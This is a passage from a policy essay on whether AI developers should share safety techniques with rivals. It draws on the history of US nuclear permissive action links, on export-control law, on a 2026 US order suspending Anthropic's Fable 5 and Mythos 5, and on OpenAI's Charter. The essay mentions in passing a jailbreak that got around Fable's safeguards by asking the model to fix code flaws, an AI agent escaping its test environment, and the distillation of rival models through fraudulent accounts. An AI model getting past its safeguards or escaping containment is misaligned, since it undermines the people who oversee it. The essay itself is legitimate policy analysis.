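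B could also misuse a finished tool. A classifier's scores show which answers contain useful detail about weapons, so a hostile government could reward a model for producing those answers. And if A included the examples its language model wrote, B could train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Before-and-after tests of the filter would not reveal either problem.

Even if both premises were true, whether A should share would still depend on how much stronger B becomes, how soon B would have found the technique anyway, and how much safer B becomes. Suppose B's capability gain costs A $500,000 a month, and B would have found the technique itself in four months. Sharing then costs A $2 million. If B would have needed a year, sharing costs $6 million, which is more than the $4 million in safety that A gained in the original example.

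B would eventually have discovered the safety benefit too, so A should count only how many months sooner B gets it because A shared. But B has a strong commercial reason to look for anything that makes its models more capable, and often a weaker reason to look for what makes them safer. If the safety and capability parts of a technique can be separated, B will probably find the capability part soon without A's help. Sharing then brings forward the safety part more than the capability part, which favors sharing.

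Some capability gain for B can even help A get what it wants. A careless rival may never install a filter that only improves safety if it slows the rival's models and annoys its customers. Companies needed no persuading to adopt human feedback, because it gave them a better product. If B would use the technique in Sheehan's example only because of the 2% gain, removing that gain could leave A with no safety benefit.

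How much a technique would help B compete also affects what B should believe about A. A loses almost nothing by sending a data filter, so B can expect to receive it but learns little about A's intentions when it arrives. If A hands over a training method that makes B's models much better, B has strong evidence that A values safety, because a company that only wanted to win would have kept the method. But until the method arrives, B has reason to doubt the promise, because keeping it would weaken A's competitive position.

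## Techniques that cannot be handed over on paper: the nuclear record

Sharing a technique may expose the giver even if the technique gives a rival little power, because teaching it takes months of close work. The United States has faced this problem with nuclear weapons. It told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, how to guard against unauthorized launches, but withheld more advanced methods from China and Pakistan.

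### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. According to a table on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the simplest American version was a mechanical combination lock. The next versions were electromechanical switches with four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. Later switches used six-digit codes, which allow a million combinations, and locked out anyone who entered too many wrong codes. If such a switch allowed ten tries, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of finding the code.

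In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the security researcher Steven Bellovin writes that the locks on American nuclear weapons are meant to stop enemies, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure, and America's allies, who were the original reason for the locks. He also quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing a lock should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

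The locks do little to prevent accidents, so designers also use environmental sensing devices. These keep a weapon from exploding unless they detect the right sequence of conditions, such as free fall and changes in pressure. A bomb that rolls off a truck would not produce that sequence.

A government has good reason to want its enemy to have both. An officer who launched a missile without orders could kill millions of people in another country. Even an accidental explosion on the enemy's own soil could start a war if its leaders mistook it for an attack. So in the sharing condition, h is enormous, while c looks small because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, said of the locks, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this."

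### Ding's four cases

The United States did not follow Agnew's advice consistently. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, used interviews and archives to find out why. He compared four cases:

| Receiver | Years | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
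| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Earlier researchers looked to the giver's motives to explain why countries share or withhold nuclear safety techniques. Helping a country secure its nuclear weapons can look like approval of them, which might encourage other countries to build their own. The receiver might also take more risks with weapons it considers safer, and the giver's leaders may lose political support for helping it. Ding argues that these motives are only part of the explanation, because some techniques are much harder to transfer than others.

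The idea behind an early lock is simple: the weapon needs a code that its guards don't have. Soviet engineers could use that idea to build their own lock without showing their warheads to Americans or putting American parts in them, so they hardly had to trust the United States.

To build a lock that can withstand a thief with tools, designers have to work it into the weapon's other components, so an adviser has to know something about those components. Much of the skill is also tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and people learn by working together. An experienced engineer might notice a weak point in someone else's design within minutes, but couldn't have listed every possible weak point in advance. For that engineer to help, one side has to show the other how its weapons work. Ding argues that scientists need to have cooperated a lot before they trust each other enough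 to do this and can do it without giving away secrets.

The Soviet case is hard to explain by political risk alone. That risk should have been very high in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, but the United States still shared the basic technology. Pakistan's case is easier to explain by motives. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, so American help might have looked like a reward. US officials also feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from RAND, an American research organization. Locks are made to stop weapons from firing, so a Pakistani general would have worried that a backdoor in an American lock could disarm his country.

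Russia fits Ding's theory, because American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, before the transfers he studied. But the sharing condition would also predict that outcome. After the Soviet Union collapsed, theft and accidents became much more likely, and a nearly bankrupt Russia was less of a rival. Sharing therefore brought a larger safety gain and a smaller competitive disadvantage than before.

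The Americans and Russians may also have had less to learn from each other's designs. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in the exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he writes that Americans and Russians cooperated as peers. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China conducted only 45 or 46.

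Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Governments have also published very little about how modern locks work, so outsiders can't judge whether a particular lock was too complex to describe on paper.

### How American and Chinese weapons scientists met

The contacts began with ordinary science. In July 1978, a few months before the United States and China established diplomatic relations, a Chinese delegation spent two days at Los Alamos. One of the visitors, the physicist Yang Fujia, gave a talk about using X-rays to study a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s with Ray Nix, who was now at Los Alamos, and the two had stayed in touch. Yang also had ties to China's nuclear weapons program that few people, even in China, knew about.

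In 1982, Yang arranged for Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, to become the first Westerner to visit the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew's hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, and he passed the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

This refusal came well before the period that Ding studied, and officials cited the treaty, not the complexity of the locks. That reason isn't fully convincing, because the United States shared complex technology with Russia after 1994 despite the treaty. One difference is that China did not join the treaty until 1992.

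In 1990, five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites at Yang's invitation. Only two were full-fledged weapons scientists, and Hecker says the Chinese knew this. The other three had links to American intelligence analysis. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada Test Site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

By then, the Americans knew enough about China's weapons to see where they could help. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on strict procedures rather than safe designs. Its warheads apparently could produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off by accident, and those explosives were not the type that resists accidental detonation. The Americans also thought Russia might already have helped China with locks. They could hardly have learned any of this without meeting the people who built the weapons.

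When Hecker returned to China in October 1994, his hosts showed particular interest in working together on weapons safety and told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They conducted one that week without his knowledge. According to the researcher Hui Zhang, whose history of the Chinese program Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads and helped China eventually put several on one missile. A test in 1996 did involve safer explosives. Since the same series of tests served both safety and warhead development, American advisers would have struggled to help with safety alone.

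Washington had approved a laboratory exchange that July, but the State Department limited it to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Hecker says that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The worry about espionage supports Ding's theory, because it concerns what close contact can expose, while the worry about Pakistan and North Korea fits the older explanation, proliferation risk. Under the new rules, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

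### The Cox Report and what survived it

In June 1998, the two sides held their most important joint event, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to protect and track nuclear material. Within a year, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee also alleged that China was using the exchange as an intelligence tool (Brandt and Hecker 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*), and China's weapons laboratories broke off contact.

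A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It also advised the government against ending scientific contacts, which it thought could improve safety. Hecker complains that Congress and the rest of the government ignored this. He has a stake, since suspicion fell on the laboratory he used to run, but he is right that nobody has proven the accusations of Chinese espionage there.

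In 2004, Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing and making China's nuclear weapons, first wanted a letter from the Department of Energy saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Cox Report had humiliated the Chinese scientists, because even their families and friends seemed to believe that they had succeeded by stealing. Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the Obama administration would not put both in writing either.

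Qian was asking for a signal that was politically risky to send. Any official who signed such a letter would have had to defend it to the Cox Report's supporters, and an administration that planned to drop the exchange at the next scandal would probably not have sent one.

Cooperation on civilian nuclear security did survive. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material. A nuclear security training center, which grew out of an agreement with the Obama administration, opened near Beijing in 2016. Stanford researchers also held workshops with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, mainly on terrorism. According to Brandt and Hecker, the workshops largely avoided the problem of sensitive technology by focusing on which threats a security system has to stop and what it must be able to do, so that China could then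 build the system itself.

The pandemic interrupted the workshops. Competition between the two countries has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit (NTI, 2026). Experts from both sides still met at the Beijing center in July 2026.

It is unclear how much safer any of this made China's weapons. Hecker believes that civilian institutes passed on what they had learned and that security improved at every Chinese nuclear site. But he isn't sure how much the weapons laboratories adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with them.

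China could also have learned from Russia. In May 1993, Russian weapons scientists traveled to China's main weapons laboratory to calibrate pressure sensors, and the two countries' laboratories were still cooperating in 2020. Hecker says very little about this cooperation is public. If Russia did supply locks, the American refusal may only have delayed China in getting them.

Close contact may have taught China more than safety. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and ran research. China's weapons laboratory later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large experiments closely tied to computer simulations. It also founded a graduate school, partly to preserve its own tacit knowledge as older scientists retired. Hecker tells this story to correct the idea that China succeeded simply by stealing. A cautious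 giver might instead conclude that joint projects are risky, because nobody can redact a way of working from them.

### Did earlier contact decide the outcome?

RAND infers from these cases that earlier contact between experts was important to the success with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. It therefore suggests that Americans get to know Chinese AI safety experts now, in case the two countries need to cooperate later.

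The cases give this only partial support. American and Soviet scientists had met at large conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958, but sharing a basic lock required little contact. The Russian case is better evidence. The Chinese case is harder to fit, because some American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other since the early 1980s, and the exchange still collapsed. Pakistan had little contact with American experts, but Washington had several other reasons to refuse.

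Contact between scientists may also have been a result of good relations rather than a cause of technology sharing. Governments on good terms let their scientists meet and are also more willing to share technology. Testing whether the meetings themselves mattered would require two countries that differed in little besides this contact, and these four cases don't include such a pair.

Even so, helping with a complex technique seems to require some contact, because the helper has to understand the receiver's problem. Contact also takes a long time to develop. Sixteen years passed between Yang's first visit to Los Alamos and the formal exchange, so it would be a mistake to wait for an emergency before starting to build it.

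RAND would avoid discussing technical matters, so as not to make Chinese AI more capable. It prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where it thinks Americans could learn something too. As of January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting. Discussing these subjects is safer, but it may not build trust between the engineers who would have to work together on anything complex. Washington had the same difficulty when it narrowed the nuclear exchange in the 1990s.

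### Which AI techniques are like a simple lock?

The idea of using one model to check another's answers is like an early lock, because B could start building its own version after reading a paragraph about it. The same goes for a warning about a particular jailbreak or an agreement to test every model before release. A can share all three without learning anything about B's systems.

Making the classifier work well in B's products is more like fitting a modern lock. A's engineers know many of the ways an installed filter can fail, but they would have to see B's systems to know which ones applied. Training a probe for B's model would require even more access.

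Some parts of AI testing are also easier to hand over than others. A can email B a list of questions and correct answers, but skill in elicitation is much harder to pass on. If a model fails because its search tool is badly configured, an experienced tester might notice and try again, while a beginner with the same instructions would report that the model was safe. Beginners learn to spot such mistakes by working beside someone who has made them.

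The nuclear exchanges suggest a way for A and B to work together while revealing less. The 1998 demonstration took place at a civilian institute rather than a weapons site. Engineers from A and B could likewise install the classifier on a model that anyone can download, then attack and repair the classifier together. B's engineers would gain much of the know-how without either company seeing the other's best model.

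If even that were too much, the companies could follow the Stanford workshops and agree only on a standard for filters. Either way, A would have trouble finding out what B did afterward, just as Hecker did with China's weapons sites.

### Differences between nuclear locks and AI

AI companies publish far more than weapons laboratories do. B can read Anthropic's papers on its classifiers and practice on free models before it speaks to A. It would need less help than a country trying to build a modern lock, and A would have fewer secrets left to expose.

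Copying software also takes much less work. A country with 600 warheads has to build and install 600 locks, but B could put a classifier on all its servers in an afternoon. A can therefore give B a finished product without teaching B the tacit knowledge, built up over years, that went into making it.

This works only until the product needs changing. Some of the first four-digit switches were apparently still in service in 1987, more than two decades after the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. Classifiers go out of date much faster, so B would need either regular updates from A or the skill to update the classifier itself, and learning that skill might require A's engineers after all.

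The last difference is that companies, not governments, hold most AI safety techniques. Los Alamos needed Washington's approval to help China, but A's managers can often decide for themselves whether to help B. They also have less control over tacit knowledge than a weapons laboratory does, since an engineer who understands the classifier can leave to work for B. If B is a foreign company, however, A may need the government's permission even to let its engineers give advice.

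## Export controls and what may lawfully be shared

If A is American and B is Chinese, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern what A may share. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The regulations cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also serve military purposes. They have no special category for AI safety, so whether A may send its classifier depends on what form it takes, who else can get it and who B is.

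### How the regulations work

A's lawyers would first ask whether the regulations cover the technique at all. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover almost everything in the United States and almost everything of American origin elsewhere, but they cover information only if it is "technology". The statute behind the regulations defines this as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product or software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A general argument for testing AI models is not technology, but instructions for building a classifier probably are.

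Most technology is no longer subject to the export regulations once someone publishes it by making it available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Posting a paper online counts as publishing, and so does giving a talk at a conference open to anyone interested. A can also send a draft to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers if it intends the work to become public. Sharing only with members of the Frontier Model Forum would not count as publishing. Some encryption software stays under the regulations even after publication unless it meets extra conditions, which could affect verification tools that use cryptography.

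The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is scientific work that researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. If A and a Chinese university studied jailbreaks together and planned to publish everything, their results would be free of control, but any unpublished material that A brought to the project would not be. A result loses the exclusion if A decides to keep it to itself. The regulations could therefore still restrict the details that Sharma and colleagues left out of their classifier paper for security.

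A company can usually send a covered item to China without a license if the item isn't on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of restricted items. One exception is for receivers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which even ordinary American items can't be sent without a license. BIS added Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, in January 2025. Other exceptions cover help with weapons programs or military intelligence. BIS can also write to a single company and require a license for a particular item. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that BIS has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

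The lawyers also have to know what counts as an export. Sending a file abroad counts, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Talking to someone or letting them look at a screen can be a release. If A's engineer explained controlled source code to B's Chinese engineer in San Francisco, A would have exported it to China. If B's engineer had since become a Canadian citizen, A would have exported it to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, and releasing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, isn't a deemed export.

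### A's classifier in each form

The table shows how these rules would probably apply, assuming that B is not on the Entity List and has no military ties, and that nothing in the package is on the Control List.

| Form | Published for everyone | Given only to B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Not covered | Covered, usually no license |
| Code | Not covered, except some encryption | Covered, usually no license |
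| Trained classifier | Not covered | Covered, usually no license |
| Engineers' help | Not covered if the teaching is open to the public | Covered, usually no license, but hard to check in advance |

The training data is the part most likely to be on the Control List, which includes technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens. If one of the model-written answers explained how to grow such a pathogen, A might need a license to send it, unless the answer only repeated public papers. A would need biologists and lawyers to go through the examples and identify any that require a license.

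The trained classifier raises a different problem. The regulations were written long before modern AI, so lawyers have to decide how to classify a set of weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. If the weights were more like object code, B's Chinese employees in California could receive them without a deemed export.

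A could also keep the classifier on its own computers and let B send text to it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. For years, a hosted classifier therefore looked like the safest way to help one foreign rival in private.

Engineers' help is the hardest to clear, because a lawyer can't approve an answer before someone has asked the question.

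Export controls favor publication over private sharing, even though attackers can study whatever is published. A could legally post its classifier where B and any terrorist could download it, but if A sent it only to B to keep it from attackers, the regulations would apply. A may therefore have honest reasons for refusing to publish the classifier and for hesitating to send it privately, but B can see only that A has done neither.

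The regulations matter even when B is American. A can email B the code without exporting it, but B's foreign engineers may receive a deemed export when they read it. This affects B only if the code needs a license, in which case B has to keep some of its own staff from reading it.

### Model weights and chips

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an export control on the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would not have covered a small classifier. It might have covered a classifier that A made by fine-tuning its largest model, though, because the rule's provisions for foreign-made weights included fine-tuned versions.

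In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so companies had to trust BIS not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control on weights, along with most of the rest of the rule, on November 19, 2026. As of December 2026, model weights no longer have their own entry on the Control List, but BIS can still restrict a particular model by letter.

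In January 2026, BIS loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let it consider sales of some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The November rule tightened other controls, making it harder for Chinese companies to use chips in other countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, in addition to the roughly 40 countries already covered.

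Under the November rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of processing performance. One Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. An American supplier equipping a joint safety laboratory in Singapore could reach that limit if Chinese companies used the laboratory's computers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Within two years, the government had dropped a control on models and extended one to this service.

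### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, had been released to fewer customers. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by News Times (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

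The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities.

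Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the letter was the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology, and that applying the military-intelligence rule to every foreigner was unprecedented.

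The letter also treated using a model as receiving it, contrary to the old advisory opinions. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might point to distillation, since a user who collects enough answers can train another model on them. But the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from it. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

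A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable on July 1, after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

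The order did not cover Anthropic's safety papers or its other models, so it is only indirect evidence about sharing a classifier. But it showed that the government could act within hours, without public warning and on disputed legal grounds, to stop a company from keeping its promises. In the earlier example, a costly offer made B about 66% sure that A was sincere, just above the 60% it needed to cancel its own project. If B also thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington will block the delivery, its confidence that the classifier will arrive falls to about 59%, and it should keep its project going.

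The commitment devices that would bind A do much less to bind the government. If the law forbids A to deliver what it promised, a $5 million penalty can't change that, and most contracts would excuse A anyway. B would be safest with something it already has and can run on its own computers, or something already public. It should trust a promise of future updates less, especially from a company that has agreed to consult the government on its releases.

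The order may also have made companies warier of sharing news of jailbreaks. According to Mayer Brown, it came after another US company warned senior officials. If reporting a flaw can take a competitor's best model off the market for weeks, companies have a good reason to keep flaws in their own models secret, and they may be tempted to report flaws in a rival's model to the government before telling the rival.

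### What happened when governments controlled hacking tools

Computer security researchers had a similar problem with export controls more than a decade ago. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added tools connected with "intrusion software" to its list. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Each member had to write the controls into its own law. China was not a member.

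The definition of intrusion software covered software designed both to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and to take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. To convince a company that its software has a serious flaw, a researcher may have to write a program that exploits it and explain how the program works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The American version that BIS proposed in May 2015 would have required licenses for exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, partly because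 its own security engineers worked in different countries. BIS never put that version into force.

In December 2017, the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. American rules that took effect in March 2022 included these exclusions and a separate license exception for many other cybersecurity exports, but still required licenses for many exports to Chinese government bodies.

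This history offers some hope for AI, because governments separated defensive sharing from the arms trade by looking at who would receive the information and why, without having to decide which facts were dangerous. A similar exclusion could let A warn B about a jailbreak that works on B's model, or describe how an AI agent escaped from its test environment. An exclusion for a whole classifier would be harder to write, because B might use the classifier for many things besides fixing a known flaw.

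But the members took four years to agree on the exclusions, and the American rules took effect four years after that. Researchers could also argue against a published proposal, whereas Anthropic received a private letter that took effect the same day.

### China's controls

A Chinese company might need its own government's permission to share a technique with A. China has a catalogue of technologies that are either banned from export or restricted, meaning that companies may export them only with a license. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added software that recommends content by analyzing users' data and some technology for talking to AI systems. To export a restricted technology, a company needs preliminary approval before beginning serious negotiations and a license after signing a contract. If the catalogue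 covered a safety technique, a Chinese company could hardly promise it to A before Beijing agreed.

China also restricts reports of software flaws. Since September 2021, it has forbidden people to give unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker, and makers have to inform the industry ministry within two days. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it, as security researchers would recommend. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

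A US official may therefore suspect that Beijing will see any warning from a Chinese company first, or block it. That is a reason to doubt that the company can do what it offers, even if its engineers are sincere. But China's controls have not stopped open publication. Alibaba let anyone download its safety filter, Qwen3Guard, and Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models in the same way. So in both countries, publication has been a more dependable way to share than a private agreement.

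### The dispute over distillation

Distillation has made American companies and officials more suspicious of Chinese ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. In September, US agencies issued an advisory on distillation. China denied the accusations.

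Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The main evidence is in the American companies' records of who used their models, which the companies can't publish in full without exposing their customers and detection methods. Many similar questions may come from a competitor training a model or from a customer testing one. Distillation is also common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The accusation is that someone used it on the American companies' models without permission and disguised the accounts.

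The dispute is relevant to A's doubt about whether B will use a technique as agreed. If A lets B query A's model thousands of times to compare safety tests, B could train on the answers. A could limit the number of queries, but B would then learn less about rare failures. A classifier that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" reveals much less than a model that writes essays, though B could still train a copy on enough of its verdicts. That copy would do A little harm if A meant to give B the classifier anyway.

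The dispute could also change the law. If BIS decided that collecting a model's answers amounts to receiving the model, every answer to a Chinese user might become an export, including the verdicts of a hosted classifier. The government would then close off a private way of helping B in order to stop a kind of copying that hardly applies to a safety filter.

### Do export controls prove that an offer is insincere?

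A Chinese official could argue that a country that blocks chips and cuts off foreign users does not really want to help China make its AI safer. Gorbachev used similar reasoning when he doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology, because the United States would not share even milk factories. The timing in November 2026 seems to support the official's argument. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule on chips. That same month, Treasury Secretary Bessent was talking about exchanging best practices with Beijing.

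But a control is evidence of insincerity only if sincere governments would be less likely than insincere ones to impose it. Advanced chips make B's models much more powerful, so a government that wanted to share safety techniques might still withhold the chips. Suppose 95% of sincere governments and 99% of insincere ones would restrict chips. If the official started out 30% sure that Washington was sincere, the controls should lower that only to about 29%.

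A refusal to let A send B a bioweapons filter would be very different, because the filter adds little to B's power. If 10% of sincere governments and 60% of insincere ones would refuse, the official's confidence that Washington is sincere should fall from 30% to about 7%. The official should therefore judge Washington by how it treats harmless items rather than by how many controls it has.

The argument is even weaker against companies. A didn't write the export rules and may have lobbied against them, so the controls can make its promise unreliable without revealing anything about its intentions. If A applies for any license it needs before making the offer, B has more reason to believe that A is serious and can deliver. A could also ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the June letter showed that companies can rely on such opinions for more than a decade and still be surprised.

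A government can't use export controls as an excuse for not sharing, because it can change its own rules. Washington could write a license exception for a short list of safety techniques and name the Chinese companies that may receive them. Its rules already accommodate vulnerability reports, and Morrison Foerster mentions that the November rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably systems that choose which videos or products to show people. An exception for bioweapons filters would pose little security risk. If US officials kept offering to share such filters but would not write the exception, Beijing would be right to doubt them.

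### Do export controls make sharing affordable?

Someone in Washington could argue the opposite, that the United States can share safety techniques at less risk because it controls chip exports. Suppose sharing a technique would bring A $4 million in safety but cost it $5 million in lost business. If a chip shortage kept B from exploiting much of what it learned, A's loss might fall to $3 million, and A would gain by sharing. On this view, the controls make A's offer more believable because they give A less reason to break its promise.

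This argument works best for techniques that help B only if it has a lot of computing power. It works badly for techniques that save computing power, such as training on human feedback, which made a small model more useful than a much larger one. Such a technique is worth most to a company that can't buy enough chips, so the controls could increase what A loses by sharing it. Distillation also weakens the argument, because a company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to catch up.

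The protection may also disappear before A has to deliver what it promised. The US government changed its chip policy three times between May 2025 and November 2026. If A makes a promise because it expects B to be short of chips, another policy change could leave A with too much to lose by keeping the promise.

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares discoveries in return for restraint, but a deal can become impossible if its lead is too large. Export controls can also make B less willing to accept what A offers, as the suspicion over Nvidia's H20 chips showed. B may wonder why A restricts its hardware but is eager to supply its safety software.

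American companies have continued to publish safety work since the US government began its broad chip controls in October 2022. Anthropic described its classifiers in 2025, and OpenAI released free classifiers the same year. This fits the argument but hardly proves it, because both companies had other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers and impressing regulators. A bioweapons filter also gives B so little capability that A would risk little by sharing it, whether or not B had enough chips.

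## Offers between competing companies

Export controls matter less when A and B are both American. Several American AI companies have made promises that would benefit their rivals, so B can look at how those promises turned out.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in 2018 in its Charter, a statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

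To qualify, a rival must have acceptable values, take safety seriously, and be both close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. The Charter gives a measure only for closeness, saying a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It leaves the rest to "case-by-case agreements" and doesn't say who decides whether a rival qualifies, so presumably OpenAI would. It also doesn't define assistance, which could be anything from a few engineers to all of OpenAI's computers.

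Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years but gives itself 60%. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could argue that the rival isn't ahead. OpenAI would also be making these estimates when it could lose most of its business by admitting it was behind.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, but the new list of principles that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published in April did not repeat the promise. Leaving the promise out of a new document does not cancel it, so Euronews (2026) went too far with a heading saying that OpenAI would "no longer step aside". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, though a company can do that and still compete. He also says OpenAI will be open about how and why its principles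 change, but he doesn't mention what has become of the promise.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since made the trigger even less clear. In September 2026, he ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches' commentary *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which draws on Axios reporting. If he is right and OpenAI got there first, no rival can ever qualify. But he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and the launch materials did not show that Astra met the Charter's definition.

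Under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would also once have ended when it was judged to have built AGI. Their 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies stopped tying the payments to AGI in April 2026. An accountant could have checked a profit figure, but a rival that wanted OpenAI to keep the Charter's promise would have to argue about whose values were good enough.

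### The race to the top

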